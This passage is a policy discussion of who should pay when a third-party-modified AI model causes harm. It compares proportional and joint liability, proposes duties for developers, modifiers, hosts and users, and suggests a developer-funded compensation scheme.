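Suppose an altered model causes $20 million of harm, nobody can find whoever modified it, and a court assigns 5% of the responsibility to the original developer, as the jury did with Hobart. If each party pays only its own share, the developer pays $1 million and the victims lose the other $19 million. If the victims can claim the full amount from any liable party, as the EU's Directive allows, the developer pays all $20 million.

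Dividing the duties by what each party can do avoids some of this unfairness. The original developer would test the model without its refusals before release and warn others of what it found. The modifier would answer for its changes, the hosting site would respond to credible reports, and the user would answer for how they used the model. If the modifier couldn't be traced and the developer had done its job, victims would still need someone to compensate them. A fund financed by large developers could do that without treating them as wrongdoers, but unless it charged more for riskier releases, careful companies would pay for losses caused by careless ones.
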